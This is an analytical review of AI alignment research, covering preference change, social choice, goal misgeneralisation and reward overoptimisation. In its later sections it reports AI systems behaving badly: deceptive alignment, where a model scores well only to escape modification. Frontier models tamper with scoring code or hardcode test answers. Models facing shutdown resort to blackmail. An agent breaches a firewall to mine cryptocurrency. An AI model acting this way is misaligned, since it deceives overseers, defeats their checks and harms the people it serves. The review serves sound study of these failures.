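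Russell does not seem to have a settled answer. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and colleagues discuss correcting people's inconsistent answers to recover their "true" values. They ask whether such values correspond to anything real, and whether somebody could abuse the correction to remove inconvenient opinions.

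Spizzirri argues more broadly that several difficulties reinforce each other. Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to value, people's values conflict, and a widely used machine changes what the words for those values mean. For example, a user may approve an action only because the assistant has spent months building her trust. Her approval fits the designers' idea of consent, but perhaps she has not consented in the sense that matters. Spizzirri concludes that no fixed description of values will remain adequate, and he thinks Russell's design reduces this problem without removing it. He would prefer a machine whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, but he acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is possible. Such a machine would also be harder to check, since its standards could change along with its behaviour.

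### Preferences that the machine can change

An assistant that builds up a user's trust has changed the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting the reward function $R_\theta$ change during the game. The parameter $\theta$ describes the person's state of mind, which the machine's actions can affect.

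In the main example, a system can recommend conspiracy theories to Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first recommendation scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. Suppose that recommending nothing scores 0 and the system has ten opportunities to make a recommendation.

| Whose judgement counts | Score for ten conspiracy recommendations | What the system should do |
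|---|---|---|
| Bob's original judgement, throughout | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | Recommend none |
| Bob's judgement at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Recommend them every time |
| Bob's judgement at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Recommend them every time |

Most people would side with the earlier Bob. But if he had started as a believer, the same rule would tell the system to keep him one, and to win him back if he ever lost interest. Serving the earlier self can also make the later one miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

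The scores alone do not show whether an influence is good or bad. A child who hates piano lessons until she learns to enjoy them could have the same scores as Bob. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that the same influence can seem desirable if the story changes and the mathematics stays the same.

Making the system less far-sighted helps only in some cases. When outcomes are judged moment by moment, converting Bob breaks even after two recommendations and produces a gain only from the third, so a system that looks two steps ahead has nothing to gain by converting him. But clickbait gets more clicks now and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system chooses clickbait that a far-sighted one would avoid.

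Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts, and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction by the system. The rule extends Russell's idea of a beneficial machine to each of a person's selves, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction. The objection therefore still applies to the basic assistance game, whose guarantee assumes that $\theta$ stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to treat changing selves.

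### Adding up what many people want

When a machine affects many people, modest-looking conditions leave only one way to combine their preferences, as the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that the machine and all the people maximise expected utility, that the people agree about the probabilities, and that the machine prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs,

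$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

with weights that do not depend on $x$. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone with an equal chance of turning out to be any of the $n$ people would want the highest average.

The theorem provides no way to compare one person's utility with another's. Multiplying someone's utility function by ten changes none of their choices but gives them ten times as much influence on the sum, so we cannot learn the right scale by observing people's choices. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends Russell's model to several people, and one version assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1 over all the options.

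That assumption favours people with narrow tastes. For example, nine diners are choosing among ten restaurants. Eight of them like the first nine restaurants equally and dislike the tenth, so each gives 1/9 to every restaurant but the last. The ninth diner likes only the tenth and gives it 1. The tenth restaurant's total is 1 and every other restaurant's is 8/9, so the group picks the one restaurant that eight of the nine diners dislike. Any other scale would also favour somebody, and choosing between scales is an ethical decision.

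Preferences to harm others cause trouble even when people's preferences can be compared on an agreed scale. If 1,000 spectators would each gain 0.1 from seeing a man humiliated, and he would lose 50, their total gain of 100 exceeds his loss, so maximising the sum means humiliating him. Harsanyi's solution was to exclude hostile preferences such as sadism and envy. This protects the man, but it relies on a moral judgement that does not come from the preferences, which supports the claim that preferences are not the final standard. Russell treats both malicious preferences and comparison between people as open problems.

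### Why people might mislead the machine

When several people share a machine, its payoff is no longer the same as any one person's. The machine maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, while each person wants as much as possible for herself, so she may gain by exaggerating her preferences. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to this case. If people care little about their demonstrations apart from the effect on the machine, the only deterministic rules that never reward strategic behaviour are those that allow only two outcomes or let one person decide.

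In a sequel, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from its users. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues propose that AI systems learn from actions that have real consequences for the people who take them.

Suppose three colleagues have a robot cook, which will make everybody the most popular of three dishes and break ties at random. Ana values curry at 0.55, soup at 0.40 and salad at 0.05, and her colleagues have picked soup and salad. If she only has to name a dish, naming curry produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, while naming soup gets her soup, worth 0.40, so she does better by lying. Now suppose the robot instead learns their preferences by watching what each of them cooks and eats for lunch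 the day before. Over the two days, cooking curry is worth 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88 to Ana and cooking soup is worth 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80, so she does better by cooking the dish she prefers. For votes of this kind, this change reduces the share of possible preferences for which a voter could gain by lying from a third to a ninth. If people care enough about their own actions compared with the machine's, the share falls to zero.

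This answers the problem of strategic behaviour, at least for a machine that watches people going about their lives. It does not help much with ratings, since a rater loses nothing by clicking on the worse of two chatbot answers. Honest behaviour may also reveal too little. Ana's curry shows that she likes curry best, but not how much she would mind soup. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a machine that learns only each person's favourite can keep choosing badly for the group for as long as it runs.

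### Choosing a voting rule

Conitzer and colleagues propose that AI developers use social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's theorem from 1951. Suppose a method always produces a consistent group ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two. Arrow proved that such a method must make one person a dictator. Harsanyi's sum avoids this by using the strength of people's preferences, which is why it needs a common scale. Methods that use only rankings usually give up the condition about pairs, and they can then disagree with each other. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters, who might be rating three chatbot answers:

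| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant run-off removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Pairwise contests form a cycle in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The ranked-pairs method ignores the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, so B wins.

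Developers who pool ratings from many people already use such a rule, whether or not they chose it. Standard forms of RLHF amount to the Borda count, which handles near-duplicates badly. If the developers add a slightly worse copy of B that every voter ranks just below B, the extra points for beating the copy put B ahead of C by 47 to 35. Chatbots often produce several nearly identical answers, so this could easily happen.

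Social choice theory can prevent some mistakes of this kind. Suppose three raters would honestly give an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of ten. The first can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but she cannot move the median, which stays at 6. Gibbard's theorem does not rule out this protection, because it assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order, whereas this rater always prefers a result closer to 3. A 2026 survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, reports that researchers have identified conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable requirements for combining opinions. But social choice theory does not determine which requirements matter most or whose opinions to collect. Conitzer and colleagues also consider giving different groups their own AI systems, which would avoid forcing one result on everybody but could bring the systems into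 conflict.

### Agreed rules instead of a sum

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone should try to maximise humanity's combined preferences. They think the calculation would be intractable, that no company or government has an incentive to build an impartial machine, and that such a machine would concentrate enormous power. They propose instead that people negotiate rules for each kind of system, much as they agree on traffic laws. People can agree on such rules without sharing a scale of value.

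When people cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the rules they would hypothetically have agreed on. This gives whoever works out the hypothetical agreement a great deal of discretion. Negotiated rules also have gaps, as contracts do, and to fill them sensibly a machine needs some idea of what the parties wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as evidence for this purpose, which means that much of Russell's method for learning preferences could still be used.

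The two approaches still lead to different decisions. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. A machine that added up everyone's enjoyment would reproduce the stories once enough readers wanted them, while one that respected the veto would refuse however many did.

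## The case that training does not install the stated objective

A utility function, a guardrail or a copyright holder's veto is of little use unless developers can get the machine to respect it. Developers train a modern network rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They choose an objective, and the training process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network scores well on it. Some researchers argue that the network may still end up pursuing something else. If they are right, neither Russell nor the defenders of stated objectives can assume that a trained machine will pursue the objective its developers chose.

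A robot could earn points for exactly the right thing and still learn to pursue something else that merely coincided with those points in training. This fault differs from misspecification, in which the designer awards points for the wrong thing. The vacuum robot that empties its bin onto the carpet is an example of misspecification, because it faithfully pursues the objective it was given.

### The agent that ran past the coin

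Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, so the reward matches the aim of the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then moved it to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

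In training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same points, so the reward could not favour either goal, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal doesn't. They consider it potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach very bad states.

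Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the new environment. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of that path if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over many possible ones, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability if it came from a device with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward and, on average,

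$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

A goal in this sense is only a good summary of what the agent does.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was an error depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, and the training reward was consistent with either. In another maze, the agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

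Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. This fix is easy, but only for someone who already knows that the coin's position is the problem. CoinRun already generates its levels at random so that agents learn robust skills, but that variation did not separate the coin from the wall.

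### Searching inside the network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had already described a more worrying version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They distinguish between what people optimise a system for and what, if anything, the system itself optimises. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it.

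Training searches for a network that does well on the developers' objective. The network it finds might itself search for plans, and would then choose them by a second objective, which nobody wrote. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two problems that can result. The outer alignment problem is the gap between what people want and the training objective, and the inner alignment problem is the gap between the training objective and the network's own. Suppose an agent earns a point for reaching a door, and all the doors in training are red. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, it might head skilfully for the furniture. Rewriting the reward would not help, because the designer did want the agent to reach a door.

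A network of this kind could also have some other goal and understand that training will change it if it scores badly. Such a network would have a reason to score well until training is over. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Good test results would then be weak evidence that the network has the stated objective.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces optimisers are "very poorly understood", and that developers might be able to prevent training from producing them. The CoinRun experiment does not show that training produced an optimiser, since an agent that always runs right may not be searching for anything. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of their agent that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different proxies, which makes it hard to say that the agent had a single goal.

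### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, who proved the theorems about power-seeking, took the argument further in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He thinks the word "reward" misleads people into treating a training signal as something the trained agent wants. Suppose somebody presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as a tendency to grab rubbish when it comes into view. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek it. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish would even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

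Under certain conditions, some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these conditions do not hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. He compares this with people, who can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and never take it.

He concludes that researchers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and instead work out which training experiences produce good motives. This counts against the standard model's critics as much as its defenders, because the Midas argument assumes a machine that maximises what people told it to, and Russell's remedy is to give the machine something better to maximise.

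In a 2023 note, Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees with him and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a forum for AI researchers and enthusiasts. LeCun's proposed machine does seem to be an exception, because it would predict the cost of each plan and choose the plan with the lowest. Language models are another difficult case because they have learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have a tendency to think about the score, which training could strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and he has since said that he finds reward-seeking more likely than he did then.

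Reward hacking by current models does not refute him, though. A coding model might write the expected answers into its program so that the program passes a test without solving the problem. The model has then earned reward in an unintended way, but reward may not be its goal.

### Oreos and sheepdogs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a far bleaker conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central prediction, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. The chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" compares training with evolution. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a taste for sugary and fatty food led people's ancestors to eat healthily, until technology produced Oreos and Doritos.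 What people pursued had always differed slightly from what evolution favoured, and technology made the difference large. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI to fail in much the same way.

Evolution is good evidence that a search for one thing can produce creatures that pursue another. It is a poorer guide to how large the difference will be when the people running the search can watch the results and change their methods. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, an essay responding to the book, argues that training a model for a task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. Breeding also produces unintended behaviour, though people mostly manage to live with it. For example, a sheepdog may round up children because the tendency it inherited is broader than its job.

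Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that no breeder has worked with an animal cleverer than herself. That is a fair reply, but it depends on what superhuman machines would do, and the example of evolution cannot show that. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven and lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions it leaves open.

### Cheating that spreads

Language models provide more direct evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave outside programming. Changing the training instructions to permit the cheating largely prevented this wider misbehaviour. The misbehaviour is hard to explain if a network simply acquires the objective it is trained on, because the programming training did not reward it.

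*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced both results in a simple, publicly available training environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Without countermeasures, reward hacking raised the models' scores on tests of misalignment. Training in environments that were harder to exploit reduced the effect, as did the changed instructions, a method called inoculation prompting.

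It sounds perverse to prevent bad behaviour by asking for it. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) explains the idea with a simple model. Let $T(M, C)$ be how strongly model $M$ shows a trait in context $C$, and let $T^*$ be the level that earns the most reward. Training has to close the gap

$$T^* - T(M, C)$$

Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks and the reward favours cheating on 90%. Training must then greatly increase how often the model cheats, and the change may carry over to other situations. If an instruction to cheat already brings the rate to 85%, only five percentage points remain, and there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. As this account predicts, instructions that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training gave better protection afterwards. This result also fits Turner's picture,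 because a model that cheats against its instructions may be strengthening a tendency to disregard what people want, whereas one that cheats on request is following instructions.

The method can have side effects. Another paper from the same month, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), suggests that an inoculated trait may survive and appear only when something in the context triggers it. In one of its experiments, inoculating a model against answering in Spanish also changed how far it learned to write in capitals, and the researchers could not explain why. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites one case in which the method suppressed a trait developers wanted, and another in which both wanted and unwanted traits came to depend on features of the prompt.

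*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to inoculate models by training them on invented documents meant to give them a belief that would stop the misbehaviour from spreading. In behavioural tests, the models appeared to have acquired the belief, yet reward hacking still made them more misaligned. The documents themselves raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, mainly on a test of whether models would disrupt monitoring. A model can apparently pass a test for a belief without that belief controlling what it learns next, which is a problem for attempts to install an objective by describing it.

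### Whether imitation gives machines human goals

Russell now makes his own argument that machines acquire goals nobody gave them. He told the summit in India that people want to be rich, stay alive, win votes and gain power, and Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that a system that imitates them will probably have "all of those same objectives". In *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, an interview with Sinha early in 2026, he added that the systems acquire these objectives "for themselves". The robot that watches people drink coffee and then wants some makes the same mistake. According to Mint (2026), he called training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe".

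There is good evidence that the text a model is trained on affects how it later behaves. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AI made the models noticeably more misaligned. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

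This supports the mechanism Russell describes but not his conclusion. Tice and colleagues varied text about machines and did not test whether training on text about ambitious people makes a model ambitious. The benefit from the second set of documents also suggests that developers could use imitation to make models safer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is "intrinsically unsafe".

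*Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, a research organisation developing AI without goals of its own, takes a position close to Russell's. It argues that imitation gives rise to the beginnings of goal-directed behaviour, which reinforcement learning then strengthens. Its most striking example comes from researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, who reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had opened a way through the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. This resembles human greed, which the agent could have learned by imitation, but money and computing power are also typical instrumental goals, so reinforcement learning could perhaps produce the same behaviour without any human example.

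LawZero also cites laboratory tests in which models facing shutdown resorted to blackmail. It acknowledges that the tests were partly contrived, and that a Claude model stopped blackmailing when told to put ethical principles first. A drive to survive that one instruction can override is weaker than the "very strong self-preservation instinct" that Russell described at the summit.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue almost the opposite of Russell's case. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. A machine that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very bad imitation of a person, and training pushes towards accurate imitation.

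According to one objection, accurate prediction may require part of the network to decide what to think about. That part would have the goal of predicting well and might seize computers to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the calculation. The simplest explanation of its experience is that its choices affect only the calculation, so it would have no reason to plan for the outside world.

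Cohen and Hutter's argument is persuasive about the risk of extinction from systems that only imitate people. It does not rule out an imitator that steals or blackmails, since people do both. It also doesn't cover the reinforcement learning that companies add after imitation training, and Cohen and Hutter say that other types of AI worry them. The evidence so far favours a more modest version of Russell's claim, in which imitation gives a model many human tendencies, good and bad, and later training and the situation affect which ones appear.

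### A network trained on an assistance game

The same problem applies to Russell's redesign. Suppose engineers train a network on many rounds of the paperclip game, with a simulated human who plays well. In the game's solution, the machine infers how much she values paperclips and makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A network could get the same score by learning to make a large batch of whatever she has just made, so training on that score could not distinguish between the two strategies.

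Now suppose she has run out of wire for paperclips and can make only staples. A machine that follows the solution would learn nothing from her two staples, because she had no choice, so it would make 50 of each. The copying network would make 90 staples. If a paperclip is worth 0.8 to her and a staple 0.2, the mixed batch is worth 50 and the staples are worth 18. The mathematics of the game is still correct, but it does not describe the network that the engineers built.

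One reply from Russell's side is that the objection is no reason to return to fixed objectives, since a network trained on those may learn the wrong goal too. Russell also doesn't defend the way companies now build AI. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes him as saying that Yudkowsky and Soares see no way to make a system both superintelligent and safe. He thinks there is one, but calls it "a long, narrow, difficult technology path" that developers are not following.

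Russell could also answer that engineers should build the solution into the machine instead of hoping that training finds it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he asks for technologies that respond to human values "by their very constitution", and in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* he calls for formal mathematical guarantees. If engineers write the code that updates the machine's beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the best action, they know what its objective is. Outside a toy game, however, the machine would also need a model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and at present a network would almost certainly have to learn that model. If the learned model took two staples to mean "she likes staples" whatever the circumstances, the machine would reason correctly from it and still make the same 90 staples, though engineers would at least know which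 component to test.

One reply is that uncertainty might prevent some wrongly learned goals. The CoinRun agent went wrong because its training fitted two goals and it settled on one. A machine that kept both goals under consideration could notice when they conflicted and ask a person which to pursue. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) offers some support for this. It reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin when it continued learning in levels with the coin in new places, without being told what earned points there. This was an easier test than the original, in which the agent never saw such levels during training. People could also list the plausible goals for this game in advance, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

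## Whether stronger optimisation makes a wrong objective more harmful

Even if training gave a network exactly the objective its developers chose, the theorems on incomplete proxies imply that optimising that objective hard enough could still ruin whatever it left out. Experiments can show how often this happens in practice. Some optimise one model more and more strongly for a high proxy score. Others give the same proxy to models of different ability, which more directly tests Russell's claim that the harm grows with the machine's capability.

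### Pushing one proxy too far

Measuring the effect of stronger optimisation with human raters would take an enormous number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the true score changed.

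They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. In both cases the true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gain in true score well:

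$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast the answers improve at first and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors catch up. The shape of each curve is the same whatever the constants are, so we can work out how much of the best possible gain is left at different distances:

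| Distance from the original model (peak = 1) | Gain left, best-of-$n$ | Gain left, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | −300% | −30% |

According to the formulas, optimising somewhat too far does little harm, but optimising much too far leaves people worse off than with the original model. The bottom rows are extrapolations. Best-of-$n$ sampling can hardly reach them, because going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 only increases $d$ from about 2.4 to 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it at 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward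 model.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall, because independent errors that follow a bell curve, as in the example from Kwa and colleagues, slow the improvement but don't reverse it. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation leads to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

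This suggests collecting new ratings during optimisation. Suppose developers retrain the proxy $k$ times, each round covers an equal share of the distance, and the constants stay the same. The gain then becomes $d(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$, so the peak and the distance to it are both $k$ times as large. This is encouraging for people who would keep a stated objective and correct it, but it is a calculation, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds get very short.

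Gao and colleagues also found a result that counts against Russell's argument. They optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model gained less because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was about the same. The more capable model therefore did not exploit the proxy more. However, they tested only two sizes, and neither model could manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

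### How much optimisation the data can support

More ratings make a proxy safer to optimise, but only slowly, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Developers have $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers and allow a divergence of at most $K$. Whatever method they use, the average gain in quality is at most

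$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. The reason is fairly simple. With $M$ comparisons, the developers learn about at most $2M$ answers, so the best they can hope for is to pick the best of those. Picking the best of many random draws gets harder to improve on as the number of draws increases.

If $p = 1$, which is generous, the ceiling with 1,000 comparisons and no limit on divergence is 3.9 standard deviations above average. With a million comparisons it is 5.4, an increase of 38%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow at the same rate as $\ln(pM)$. Developers miss possible improvements if they allow less divergence than this, and risk optimising the proxy's errors if they allow more.

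To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained much smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. The predicted formula, the square root of a logarithm, accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. They have not yet tested the prediction with human preferences, or by training a language model instead of choosing among its answers.

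### Giving the same proxy to more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt varied the agent's ability more widely. They built nine proxy rewards in four simulations and trained networks of very different sizes on each.

In one simulation, an agent drives some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their car on the slip road and never merged, which can score better on the proxy. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one wants to join. Merging might slow all 20 to 50 miles an hour. If the last car stops instead, the others can do 60 and the average across all 20 rises to 57, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

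| Simulation | Proxies that did harm as networks grew | Proxies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes; speed in place of journey time; speed measured only near the junction | Too small a penalty for accelerating |
| Restrictions in an epidemic | Political cost left out | Too little weight on health |
| *Riverraid*, a video game | None | Too little weight on smooth flying; a penalty for shooting |
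| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Health risk in place of the cost of treatment | None |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In all of these except the insulin case, it fell suddenly, at a size where the network switched to a different strategy. Results for smaller networks would have given little warning of this. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so checking that a proxy usually agrees with what people want isn't enough.

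I would count only the three traffic cases as clear harm, however, if the question is whether people were worse off.

In the epidemic simulation, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital admissions and restrictions low. The true reward fell only because early restrictions are unpopular. In the insulin simulation, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure for a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a patient who could afford more insulin might well prefer the lower risk.

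The effect also depends on which kind of ability increases. Larger networks did no harm in *Riverraid*, but longer training under the proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad strategies automatically by comparing each network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Every detector they tried did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

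### Cheating by frontier models

Unlike these networks, modern language models can often identify what their designers want. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that this had not solved the problem. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes programming tasks in which OpenAI's o3 tampered with the scoring code or looked up the stored answer instead of writing a real solution. After o3 produced one such plan, the researchers asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and it answered no every time.

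How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and about 30% on another, perhaps because it could see the whole scoring program in the second set. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. On one task, it planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. Each wording was tested in only 20 runs, so the differences could be due to chance. People who attempted METR's tasks also had a financial incentive to cheat, but METR knew of only one who had done so in a similar way.

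By June 2026 cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended on how METR scored the runs in which it detected cheating:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
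|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR (2026) does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating, but excluding cheats removes most of the evidence from some of the longest tasks. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

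Measuring how often a single model cheats can't show what causes the cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closer by comparing four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further with reinforcement learning. The paper tests the models in eight situations, only some of which involve programming. For instance, a sales agent short of its quota could record an invalid sale, and an agent asked to summarise a missing article could invent a summary.

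In every pair, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited the scoring between 32% and 170% more often. The average increase was 301% on programming tasks and 43% on the others. Part of the increase comes from greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough into a task to cheat. This makes a model's motives harder to measure, but it fits Russell's argument quite well, because he expects harm to come from competence rather than malice.

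Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this way cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as with extensive reasoning.

### Do newer models cheat less?

Developers have somewhat reduced the problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), which describes their testing, reported that the two models wrote code to fit particular tests about two-thirds less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude models also had the lowest rates in the comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest.

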